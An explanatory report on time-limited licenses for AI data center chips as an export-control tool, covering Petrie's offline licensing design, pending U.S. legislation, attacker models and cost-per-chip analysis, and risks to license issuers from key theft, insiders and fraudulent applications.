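# How time-limited licenses on AI chips can fail under attack

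## How a time-limited license on an AI chip works

A time-limited license for an AI chip is a signed digital message that lets one particular chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working until its owner loads a new license. These chips are AI accelerators, which are processors, mostly data center GPUs, built to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed such licenses mainly to enforce U.S. export controls, which limit who abroad may buy the country's most capable chips. A future international agreement on AI could also use them.

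The license that keeps a chip running is a small file that applies to only that chip. The issuer, which could be a regulator, a chipmaker or a group of states, decides which chips get these files and signs them. An export license is a separate legal permit that covers a sale, and an exporter may already need one from the government to ship restricted chips abroad.

Export controls are strongest at the moment of sale. Afterwards a government has little control over the hardware, and a GPU that a middleman diverts to a barred buyer works as well as one that stayed in its approved data center. A license that needs renewing extends the government's control through the chip's working life. A stolen chip runs only until the licenses already loaded on it are used up. The issuer can also refuse to renew a known, lawful owner's license, for instance after a developer finds dangerous capabilities in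 a new AI model. Neither case requires a shutdown command, because the chip stops unless it receives a new license.

### Where the idea came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls on AI chips, had asked for technical mechanisms that might support those controls. Researchers responded in two January 2024 papers with versions of the same proposal. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made the broader case in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that ordinary export controls broad enough to work hurt American firms and allied customers, and that smugglers were evading the controls anyway. They proposed a hardened "security module" on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless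 its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it, was genuine and up to date. It could also require a current "operating license", which they likened to the product keys that unlock paid software.

In the other paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation looked for technical features that could exempt a chip from export controls that would otherwise cover it. So from the start the idea included an incentive for chipmakers, because building in the mechanism might let them sell to customers they would otherwise lose.

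*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, April 2024) set out a specific design in detail, which Petrie called a somewhat opinionated best guess. The aim was the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update within about a year, including to chips already sold. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take roughly three months and something more robust six, with better-protected hardware to follow in two to four years. The job looked easier than building the limiter Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining, since a license check does not have to tell one kind of workload from another. Aarne, Fist and Withers similarly estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

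### Petrie's design, step by step

The owner collects the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the issuer, by email if necessary, perhaps with details of who will use the chips, where and for what. If the issuer approves, it creates and signs licenses for those chips. The chipmaker's existing servers can then distribute the license files, so the regulator does not have to run much infrastructure. Petrie would not let chipmakers decide whether to approve a license, because they have a reason not to refuse their own customers. The chip never needs a network connection, since the owner can carry the file to a machine that is cut off from the internet. The proposal is therefore called "offline licensing".

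Each license contains a chip ID, a license number and an allowance, all covered by a signature. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces the chip's work. Petrie chose cycles because they track running time closely and every AI chip can already count them. Measuring how hard a chip works, or what it works on, would require a more precise metric, but the aim was only to turn chips on or off.

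The issuer signs each license with a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature matches the license, and the check fails if a single digit has changed. An owner can therefore read, copy and store a license, but cannot raise its allowance or create a valid new one.

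When the chip powers up, the first check concerns the firmware and not the license. Under secure boot, a small trusted component verifies that the chipmaker signed the firmware, and the chip does not start otherwise. The firmware then looks in local storage for a license and tests it:

- The chip ID in the license must match the chip's own. Without this, one license could run thousands of chips.
- The license number must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before. The chip has to remember only one number, and the owner has to load licenses in order, since using number 12 makes number 11 worthless. This is the defense against replay, the presenting of an old valid message so that it counts again.
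- The allowance must be a sensible figure. Petrie gives a negative number as an example of one that is not.
- The signature must match the message and the issuer's public key.

If no license passes, the chip outputs an error message saying that it needs one and does no computing. If one passes, the chip records the license's number as used, in storage that survives a power cut, and adds the allowance to its meter, which counts how much of the license is left. The meter runs down as the clock ticks, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another license. An owner who has stored several in advance should notice little. Halting doesn't damage the chip, and even after months it starts again as soon as it receives a valid license.

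Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles a second). Because the license counts cycles, it has no fixed expiry date. It lasts more than nine and a half days at 1.2 gigahertz, and a chip that is switched off uses none of it. A chip running all year at 1.7 gigahertz would need about 54 such licenses, so a data center with 10,000 of these chips would need more than half a million a year. A computer could easily sign that many, but an office might find it hard to approve them with care.

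Shorter licenses cut off a smuggled chip sooner, but they also use up storage faster. The chip must record the number of its last license somewhere the owner cannot rewrite, and such storage is scarce. Petrie suggests using eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn once and never restore, as a monotonic counter, a number that can go up but never down. A chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If it had a hundred and used one per license, it would run out after about 680 days with licenses as long as Petrie's sample, well before most owners would want to retire it. Making those hundred bits last five years would require licenses of at least 18 days each.

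The chip marks a license as used when it begins, so the owner loses any remaining time whenever the power goes off. A machine that restarts every day would use up a week-long license each day. Saving the remaining time would require storage that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot, which is harder to provide than a fuse.

Petrie proposes a different arrangement for chips with no secure storage. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner passes the request to the issuer, the issuer signs it, and the chip runs for a set number of operations before it has to ask again. A signed reply to an old request won't match a new one, so the chip doesn't need to remember past licenses. The drawbacks are that the system is more complicated and the owner needs a prompt reply every time a machine restarts.

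In either arrangement, the license depends on the security of the chip's firmware. The firmware contains the issuer's public key, which the chip uses to check every license, and the chipmaker's signature protects the firmware. Anyone who can get the chip to run different firmware can replace the key or remove the check. Older firmware works too, since every chip sold before the update has a genuine, properly signed version with no license check. Chips guard against a return to old versions, called rollback, by storing a minimum version number that can only increase.

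The issuer also needs to confirm remotely that a chip has the new firmware and the raised minimum. It can do this through attestation, in which the chip reports its identity and firmware and signs the report with a private key held inside it. The chipmaker keeps a record of each chip's public key, so an outsider can check that a report is genuine. Petrie proposes that issuers also use these reports to check that owners are using their licenses and not hoarding them. If an issuer stops signing licenses, a chip can keep running until its stored licenses run out. Ten unused licenses of the size in Petrie's example would keep a chip running for more than two months.

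Petrie inferred that Nvidia's H100, a leading data center GPU in 2024, already had every feature the design strictly needs, though the space left in its protected storage was unknown. The evidence was little more than a product brief, which describes a separate security component that authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may boot, with rollback protection and key revocation. The inference is reasonable but thinly supported, because the brief shows that these features exist but not how well they withstand an owner trying to remove them.

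Petrie's design gives the least detail on how the chip is stopped. Petrie leaves that choice to the chipmaker and says the defenses will depend on it. A follow-up design from 2025 tried to fill this gap with many small security blocks spread across the chip.

### Commercial precedents

Aarne, Fist and Withers noted that some commercial hardware already checked for a license before it would work, and that much of the underlying technology was widespread. For example, iPhones block unauthorized apps, and Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised. Some multiplayer games rely on a trusted platform module, a small security component that stores keys and provides evidence of how a computer started, to keep out cheaters.

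Intel On Demand is one of two products that come closer to the proposal. Intel introduced it with its 2023 Xeon server processors, and it let customers pay to unlock features already built into the chip. Each permit works on only one processor, as in Petrie's design, but it controls much less, because the server still works without the extra features.

Nvidia's virtual GPU software uses time-limited licenses. The software lets several virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical server, use the same GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server for a limited period and renews it as it runs. If it cannot get one, the software degrades its performance rather than shutting it off at once. This is the closest everyday counterpart to a lease on computing, and it shows that many customers will accept constant automatic renewal. But the license governs only the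 GPU-sharing software, and the physical chip does not depend on it.

Both are ways of charging for things, so the stakes differ from those of export controls. A business that cheats on a software lease risks its support contract and a lawsuit to save what is usually a modest fee. A buyer cut off from advanced chips by export controls may have no lawful way to get them at any price, may be beyond the reach of American courts, and may have a government's support. CNAS cautioned that, across the field, commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. A regulator could therefore learn from a good record in software billing that the bookkeeping can work, but very little about security.

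### Where things stand in December 2026

No AI accelerator is publicly known to ship with a run-time license check of the kind Petrie described. The strongest evidence comes from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. When it presented its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, it assured customers that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", as PC Guide reported. Nvidia had reason to be blunt, because China's cyber regulator had accused it that summer of selling chips that it could shut down remotely. Schneier (2025) recorded the accusation in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The denial covers only Nvidia's products, and Nvidia has an interest in making it. Still, a license check is hard to hide from customers, because their chips would stop working without a valid license.

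American legislation has come near the idea once. In 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters about plans for a bill that would make regulators write rules for tracking chips, to confirm that they were where their export licenses allowed, and for preventing improperly licensed chips from booting. The booting rules are close to the 2024 proposals. The Chip Security Act, which Foster later cosponsored, deals with tracking.

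That bill's core requirement, in the version that went to the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment dated June 28, is that exported chips have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to impose this. A chip that fails the check would keep working. According to the committee text of March 2026, as quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the failure would be reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which must also be told of evidence that someone tampered with the mechanism.

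The mechanism also doesn't have to be in the chip. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined it broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the bill's March 2026 text lists periodic on-site audits and location pings as ways to comply. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that inspections on a predictable schedule give a dishonest owner time to put things back in order. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimated that carrying out the bill would cost $12 million in appropriated money through 2031. That is a budget for writing rules and reading reports, and an agency deciding every week which of several million chips may keep running would need much more.

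The bill does not currently require a run-time license, but one could conceivably come later. The March text also directs the Commerce Department to assess enhanced mechanisms within two years of enactment, and lets it require suitable ones within two years after that. Firmer measures could therefore follow around 2030, at the discretion of whoever is then in charge.

The Chip Security Act's chances look good. It had been one of three bills in contention for the year-end defense package, and on December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the three export-control bills needed, and that the text of the package was due within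 days. If the one-year deadline survives, the first required mechanisms would arrive around the end of 2027.

Whether chips can do even this much was in dispute through the autumn. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had said the opposite in technical discussions, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes the interview, gives their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

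Nvidia's actions since then suggest that Foster was about right. Its tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software that customers install to report on the health of their GPUs, and also on their location. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which draws on Reuters, the software uses the GPUs' confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip works on it, and can indicate which country a processor is in. It doesn't use GPS, but measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on the distance.

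NVIDIA's monitoring program was optional but is becoming a requirement for some cloud providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join the program to qualify as official partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, a small number for a company that sells millions. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

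Location checks can help detect smuggling, which a license scheme does not do by itself. A front company that keeps filing plausible applications will keep receiving licenses for chips that left the country months ago. Petrie proposed random inspections, after which the issuer would stop signing licenses for missing chips, and CNAS also wanted a way to track who owns each chip. Location reports would do part of that job more cheaply. Today, a smuggled GPU that stops responding to Nvidia's servers appears in a report but keeps working. Under a license scheme, it would stop working when its last license ran out, and its new owner, having paid a smuggler's price for it, would have a strong reason to attack the chip itself.

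## Deciding which attackers the license must withstand

The new owner of a smuggled chip would have advantages that few attackers of computer systems have. The owner has the chip in their building, decides when it gets power and which network it can reach, can open the package, and can buy spare chips to practice on and ruin. Ordinary chip security mostly protects the owner, or the owner's customers, from someone else, such as a phone thief or another tenant on the same cloud server. With a license, the people using the chip may be the attackers, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

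A license would rely on parts that engineers designed for owners who won't attack them. One such part is the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that keeps code and data safe from the rest of the machine. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), today's TEEs depend on trust that people with physical access will not attack them. That assumption is fair for a cloud company, which would lose its customers if it broke into their data, but not for a buyer who wants to remove the license check. NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for servers that several customers share. According to RAND's 2024 report, quoted in Ansari's survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

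### Two ways to fail

A license scheme fails if a chip runs when it should not, because its owner has bypassed the check or obtained a license by fraud. It also fails if a chip stops when it should be running, because of a bug, a lost connection to the issuer or deliberate sabotage. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which describes the follow-up design with many small security blocks, aims to prevent both failures. The blocks must prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips without giving anyone a way to halt lawful work, leak data or alter results.

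The two failures attract different attackers. An owner under restriction wants the chip to run, while a rival company, a hostile state or an extortionist may want someone else's chips to stop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that a state could plant a weakness in the mechanism and use it for sabotage. The state might shut chips down on a signal, or introduce small errors that slow a rival's research without an obvious cause, much as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's nuclear program. A cruder attack would be to destroy the issuer's keys, which would permanently prevent every chip from getting new licenses.

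NVIDIA has made this danger its main public objection. Its August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, called kill switches "single points of failure" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Much of the post concerns secret controls, and a license is not secret, but the objection still applies because one bad firmware release or one lost key could stop chips everywhere.

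Accidents alone could be a serious problem at data center scale. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. If a license check wrongly stopped each chip once in ten years, a cluster of that size would have about four more stops a day.

Many defenses against the restricted owner make wrongful stops more likely or more harmful. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip discards its remaining allowance if its usage readings disagree, whether the cause is cheating or a faulty sensor. Petrie and Aarne want some devices to disable themselves permanently when they detect tampering, so a false alarm would destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. A designer therefore can't simply assume the strongest possible attacker, because defending against stronger attackers puts lawful users at greater risk.

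### Who the attackers might be

CNAS sorted the situations a chip may face by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind getting caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are "very averse to being discovered". In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. "Adversary" has no geopolitical meaning here, so a company evading a regulation counts as one.

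The hardware a license needs depends largely on whether chip owners fear being caught tampering. If they do, tamper-evident hardware may be enough, provided that an inspector eventually looks at it. Such hardware doesn't prevent tampering but leaves marks that an inspector can find quickly. If owners don't fear being caught, the chip itself has to resist tampering. CNAS suggested working up to this in stages, beginning with a firmware license as an extra precaution on exports that were already going ahead to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would follow, and then chips approaching "tamper-proof". O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as making tampering impossible within the "capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor", so whether a chip qualifies depends on which attackers are considered relevant.

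Petrie and Aarne considered some likely attackers. An AI developer under domestic regulation would act covertly, using only a few trusted employees because any of them might become a whistleblower. It could plausibly report a handful of chips as lost, but not thousands. Conspiracies can still grow large, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests. A state that has signed a treaty would also act covertly, until it openly abandoned the treaty and perhaps put thousands of experts to work on the chips. It might also have helped design or manufacture the hardware and had a chance to weaken it.

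Buyers of smuggled chips have to hide the purchase, but once the chips are in a data center that no inspector will ever visit, tampering with them adds little risk because nobody will see the marks it leaves. Designers of a license for enforcing export controls should therefore assume that the owner will attack openly, even if the owner is an ordinary company with a limited budget.

Petrie's 2025 design is aimed mainly at a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret billion-dollar project, that has hardware expertise and wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats a state openly attacking chips in its possession as the more ambitious case. The 10,000-chip threshold leaves a gap, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 chips. Frontier developers now use far more, but a few thousand unlocked chips would still be enough for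 serious AI work.

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial firms trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license checks. Ansari thinks that signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle deal with them.
- Well-resourced groups outside government, operating where the authorities leave them alone, could also attack the hardware physically. Commercial tools put some of these attacks within reach, though the groups would probably use them selectively.
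- States have specialized laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits. Ansari worries more about a state secretly compromising a chip's design or manufacture, since the flaw would then be in every chip from that production run.

Ansari therefore concludes that evading the license should cost the first two tiers of attackers more than complying with it, and that tampering by a state should leave evidence. A buyer barred by export controls cannot comply, so it will instead compare the cost of an attack with the value of the chips or the price of getting computing power another way.

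Ansari also considers it "economically implausible" even for a state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. But Petrie and Aarne think a state that has openly broken with a treaty could set up a systematic process for disabling the mechanism. Neither side estimates the cost per chip, on which the dispute depends.

### Why scale decides the outcome

Someone who wants to train a large AI model needs thousands of working chips, whereas a spy who wants a secret may need to break into only one device. The important figure is therefore the average cost of unlocking each chip, which is the fixed cost of developing the attack divided by the number of chips, plus the cost of the work on each one.

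The figures in this example are invented. If developing an attack costs $10 million and applying it costs another $5,000 per chip in labor and equipment, attacking 10,000 chips costs an average of $6,000 each. If the attacker instead spends the $10 million finding a class break, a flaw that works on every chip of the same type at almost no further cost, the average is only about $1,000, and it keeps falling as the number of chips grows.

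| Chips unlocked | Attack that needs work on each chip | Class break |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15,000 per chip | $10,000 per chip |
| 10,000 | $6,000 per chip | $1,000 per chip |
| 140,000 | about $5,070 per chip | about $70 per chip |

The largest fleet in the table matches one estimate of the number of advanced chips smuggled to China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, put that number at 140,000, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. An extra $6,000 per chip would add 12 to 17 percent to the price, which a buyer with no lawful supplier would probably pay.

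Making an attack harder to develop helps little against a large fleet. If the fixed cost of development rose tenfold to $100 million, a class break would still cost only about $700 per chip across 140,000 chips. This is why Petrie (2024) prioritized attacks that could be applied cheaply to thousands of chips over those that need delicate work on each one.

The cost of unlocking each chip can rise steeply if the work sometimes destroys the chip. Suppose a chip is worth $40,000 and a fifth of attempts destroy it. To end up with 10,000 working chips, the attacker must start with 12,500, and the average cost of unlocking rises from $6,000 to $17,250. If half the attempts destroy the chip, the average cost reaches $51,000, more than the chip is worth. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to have this effect. It places thousands of security blocks right beside circuits that the chip needs for computing,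 so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging those circuits.

However, thousands of copies of the same block would share any design flaw, and an attacker who found such a flaw might defeat them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block that rest on different security assumptions.

The cost of attacking a chip will also change while the chip is in use. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, although shrinking circuits make the work harder. A chip sold today has to withstand the tools available several years from now, even though its maker can no longer change the hardware.

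### Must the scheme be nearly perfect?

Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compared the first proposals to digital rights management, the copy protection on films, games and music. In both cases a company sells a device that is supposed to restrict what its owner can do with it. Rohlf concluded that a license mechanism "must be near perfect to provide long term value".

Rohlf expected a state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and to try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Secure enclaves often contain ordinary programming errors, and one such error shared by every chip would make the attack cheap. The maker would have trouble fixing it, since the people holding the chips would want the flaw to stay. He thought the best a designer could hope for was an attack whose cost rose in proportion to the number of chips. CNAS had pointed to the iPhone's secure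 enclave as a relative success, but Rohlf answered that attackers would invest far more in defeating export controls than in unlocking phones.

The comparison with copy protection is right about the owner's position, but chips differ from films in how far one successful attack spreads. Once someone breaks the protection on a film, anyone can copy the unprotected file, whereas nobody can copy an unlocked chip. If an attack needs work on each chip, the attacker has to repeat it for every one, and the scheme can survive many successful attacks on individual chips. A class break removes this advantage, because the attacker can share the method as easily as a film. Rohlf's demand for near perfection is therefore justified for flaws that all chips share, but too strict for attacks that need a laboratory and a technician for each chip.

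The usual reply to Rohlf is that a mechanism can be useful without being perfect. Petrie and Aarne argue that it is secure enough if getting round it isn't worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sets a lower standard, that evasion should be meaningfully harder than it would be without hardware controls. Cost, delay and the risk of detection would each have to add to the difficulty.

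On the invented figures above, cost alone is not enough, since $6,000 would not deter a buyer of a $40,000 chip. Delay looks more promising when each chip needs individual work. If modifying a chip took one workstation a day, 20 workstations would need 500 days to modify 10,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that Petrie and Aarne cite, estimates that an older generation of chips stays useful for frontier AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. An attacker who started modifying 10,000 older chips when the new generation appeared would finish between a third and halfway through that period. With a class break, the delay lasts only until someone finds the flaw, and the issuer can't predict when that will happen.

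Detection depends on the owner letting inspectors in. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, claiming that surprise inspections made cheating less worthwhile. It is a bad example because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining. Ansari's comparison with international nuclear inspections is better, but those also depend on the state's consent.

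Proponents have changed their position on this point. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for devices that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips, said the devices would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Without any of those, a break could go unnoticed indefinitely, so the hardware would need to be about as secure as Rohlf demands. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne were proposing to pair the same kind of device with random inspections, intelligence work and incentives for whistleblowers.

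How secure the license must be also depends on what a government would do without it. If the chips would be exported anyway, a license that is merely expensive to defeat is an improvement, as long as it seldom stops lawful users. But if a government allows sales only because of the license, as under the RAND proposal, a class break gives the buyer a whole fleet of chips that the old rules would have denied. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before rolling back export controls, which is close to Rohlf's standard.

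Rohlf also objected that a license offers "no protection at all" unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has one, because buyers will turn to those that don't. This is too absolute, since older chips are limited in number and lose their value, but he is right about the early years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would displace the others in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If one started now, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. A firmware license could reach chips already sold much sooner, but only where the owners install it. Until then, nobody would pay more to break a license than the extra cost of buying a comparable chip without one.

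An attacker might also achieve a class break without touching a chip. Petrie and Aarne list theft of the authorization keys as an attack, and a key stolen from the issuer would work for every chip that trusts it. The cost per chip would be close to zero, however well the chipmaker had protected the hardware.

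## Issuing licenses without theft, fraud or insider abuse

When a chip checks a license, it confirms that the license was signed with the right key. The check doesn't show who used the key or whether the application behind the license was true, so a license that should never have existed can pass. This can happen in four ways. An outsider may steal the issuer's signing key, or an employee with access may sign licenses that nobody approved. An honest issuer may believe a false application. Or the signature method may have a flaw that lets an outsider forge licenses without breaking into anything.

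Nobody has yet run a licensing scheme for AI chips, but web certificates, cloud logins and game consoles rely on the same kind of digital signature, and all three have had publicly known security failures.

### Stolen signing keys

In May 2023 hackers began reading other people's email by forging login tokens, the signed messages that prove to a mail server that a user has logged in. They signed the tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators judged it to be affiliated with the Chinese government. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

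Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after a major cloud outage linked to the process. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checking software let it open government and business mailboxes. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key, and still did not know the answer when the Board reported nine months after the discovery.

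The State Department caught the intrusion only because it had paid extra for detailed logs of mailbox access. A forged chip license would have no comparable victim to notice it, because the chip's owner benefits from the forgery and the chip runs normally. The issuer would not see the forgery unless the chip reported back. A thief who supplied forged licenses to a few private data centers might go unnoticed for years.

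An issuer would also be under pressure to keep an old key, as Microsoft was, because a botched replacement could stop thousands of lawful chips. The Board recommended replacing keys often, for example monthly, but that is hard to do with chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer's public key is in the firmware, so replacing it requires updating every chip. In the 2025 design with many security blocks, the public key is part of the chip's wiring, and nobody can replace it.

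The intruder who broke into DigiNotar in 2011 issued fraudulent certificates without having to take a signing key out of the company. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs the certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, the intruder entered the company's network on June 17, reached the signing servers on July 1 and issued the first fraudulent certificate on July 10.

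DigiNotar discovered fraudulent certificates on July 19, revoked the ones it had found and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for Google. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, until the certificate's contents appeared online on August 28.

Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates and could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled and the intruder had tampered with them. Since nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine, browser makers moved to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported. The company then filed for bankruptcy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar*.

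A license issuer breached as DigiNotar was would face a worse choice. It would have to either reject every license it had signed, which would stop lawful chips, or let the fraudulent licenses keep working.

### Guarding the key

The standard protection is a hardware security module, a hardened device that holds a private key and signs with it internally, so the key never leaves. DigiNotar kept one in a physically secured room. Staff activated its keys with smartcards, but the company could not say when they had done so. Some servers automatically signed routine lists of revoked certificates, which required their keys to be active. The module protected the keys from copying, but it signed what the compromised servers sent it.

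Even so, a module limits the damage. An intruder who can use the key but not copy it loses access when the issuer regains control of its servers, whereas a copied key works from anywhere until every chip stops accepting it. The harm an intruder can do in the meantime depends on the license design. Licenses in Petrie's 2024 design never expire, so those signed during a short intrusion could keep chips running long afterwards. In the 2025 design, each license is tied to a fresh nonce, so licenses signed in advance would be useless, and a chip's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off.

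The number of signatures is also a problem. Each security block in the 2025 design generates its own nonce and needs its own license. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The Board cautioned that traditional modules may not suit every scale, but this load is probably manageable, since the fastest commercial modules make roughly 20,000 elliptic-curve signatures a second. No person could review that many signatures, though, and someone who can change the database of approved chips could obtain licenses without stealing a key. An issuer could at least have the module keep its own count of signatures, where the surrounding servers cannot change it, and compare that count with the number of approvals.

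Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not expose them all. With a million chips in batches of 10,000, a stolen key would unlock 1 percent of them. But Petrie's design is meant to keep 10,000 chips out of unauthorized hands, so the batches would have to be much smaller. Storing all the keys in one system would also defeat the purpose.

Separate keys are hard to combine with Petrie's choice to fix the public key in the wiring. A chipmaker prints every chip of a model from the same set of masks, the stencils that define the circuits. A new key would require a new mask for at least one layer, which is expensive at the most advanced factories. Writing the key into each chip after manufacture would make it cheap to give small batches their own keys, but Petrie avoided this because someone could write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

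### Insiders and shared control

A security module cannot detect that an employee whose job is to request signatures has been bribed. The usual defense is to divide the authority to issue licenses. Under threshold signing, a license is valid only if a set number of independent parties sign it. Petrie's 2024 paper suggested requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators as one possibility.

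There are two ways to require several parties to approve a license. Each party can sign with its own key, and the chip stores all the public keys and counts the valid signatures. Alternatively, each party can hold a share of one private key, and together they produce a single ordinary signature. The chip then needs only one public key, and no party ever has the whole private key.

Suppose each of three signers independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised and a 1 percent chance of being unavailable when a chip needs a license. If two signatures are enough, an attacker has to compromise at least two signers. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance of all three is 0.01³, which adds up to about 0.03 percent. Licensing stops only if at least two signers are unavailable, which is equally likely.

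If all three must sign, the chance of a successful forgery falls to 0.01³, or one in a million. But licensing then stops if any of them is absent, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent.

| Signatures required | Attacker can forge licenses | Issuer cannot sign licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
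| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The harms in the two columns differ in severity. An absence may last an hour, and owners with a few licenses in reserve would not notice it, but a compromise does damage until someone discovers it. An issuer whose customers hold reserves could reasonably choose a stricter threshold than two of three.

The calculation also assumes that the signers fail independently, but they may not if they buy the same module, run the same software or hire the same contractor. At DigiNotar, one intruder compromised all eight servers that managed its certificate authorities.

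Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single event compromises all three signers. The risk of forgery then rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.13 percent if two of three signatures are required, and from one in a million to about one in a thousand if all three are. Requiring the third signature now cuts the risk by only about a quarter, instead of about 300-fold. Adding more signers would reduce it very little, and it would be better to give each existing signer different equipment and staff.

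Each signer would also have to examine the applications independently. If three regulators automatically sign for every chip on one shared list, an insider who can edit the list can get all three signatures for any chip they add.

Allied governments may bend to the same political pressure. Rival governments are less likely to collude, so they guard better against improper licenses, but one might deliberately refuse to sign. If every license needed signatures from the United States, China and a neutral body, any one of them could stop every chip in the scheme.

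### False applications

Protecting an issuer's signing keys does not prevent someone from tricking the issuer. In January 2001 VeriSign, a leading certificate authority, issued two certificates for signing software to someone who pretended to work for Microsoft. VeriSign's keys were safe, and it found the mistake in a later audit. But Windows could not check whether VeriSign had canceled those certificates, so Microsoft had to distribute an update that specifically blocked them.

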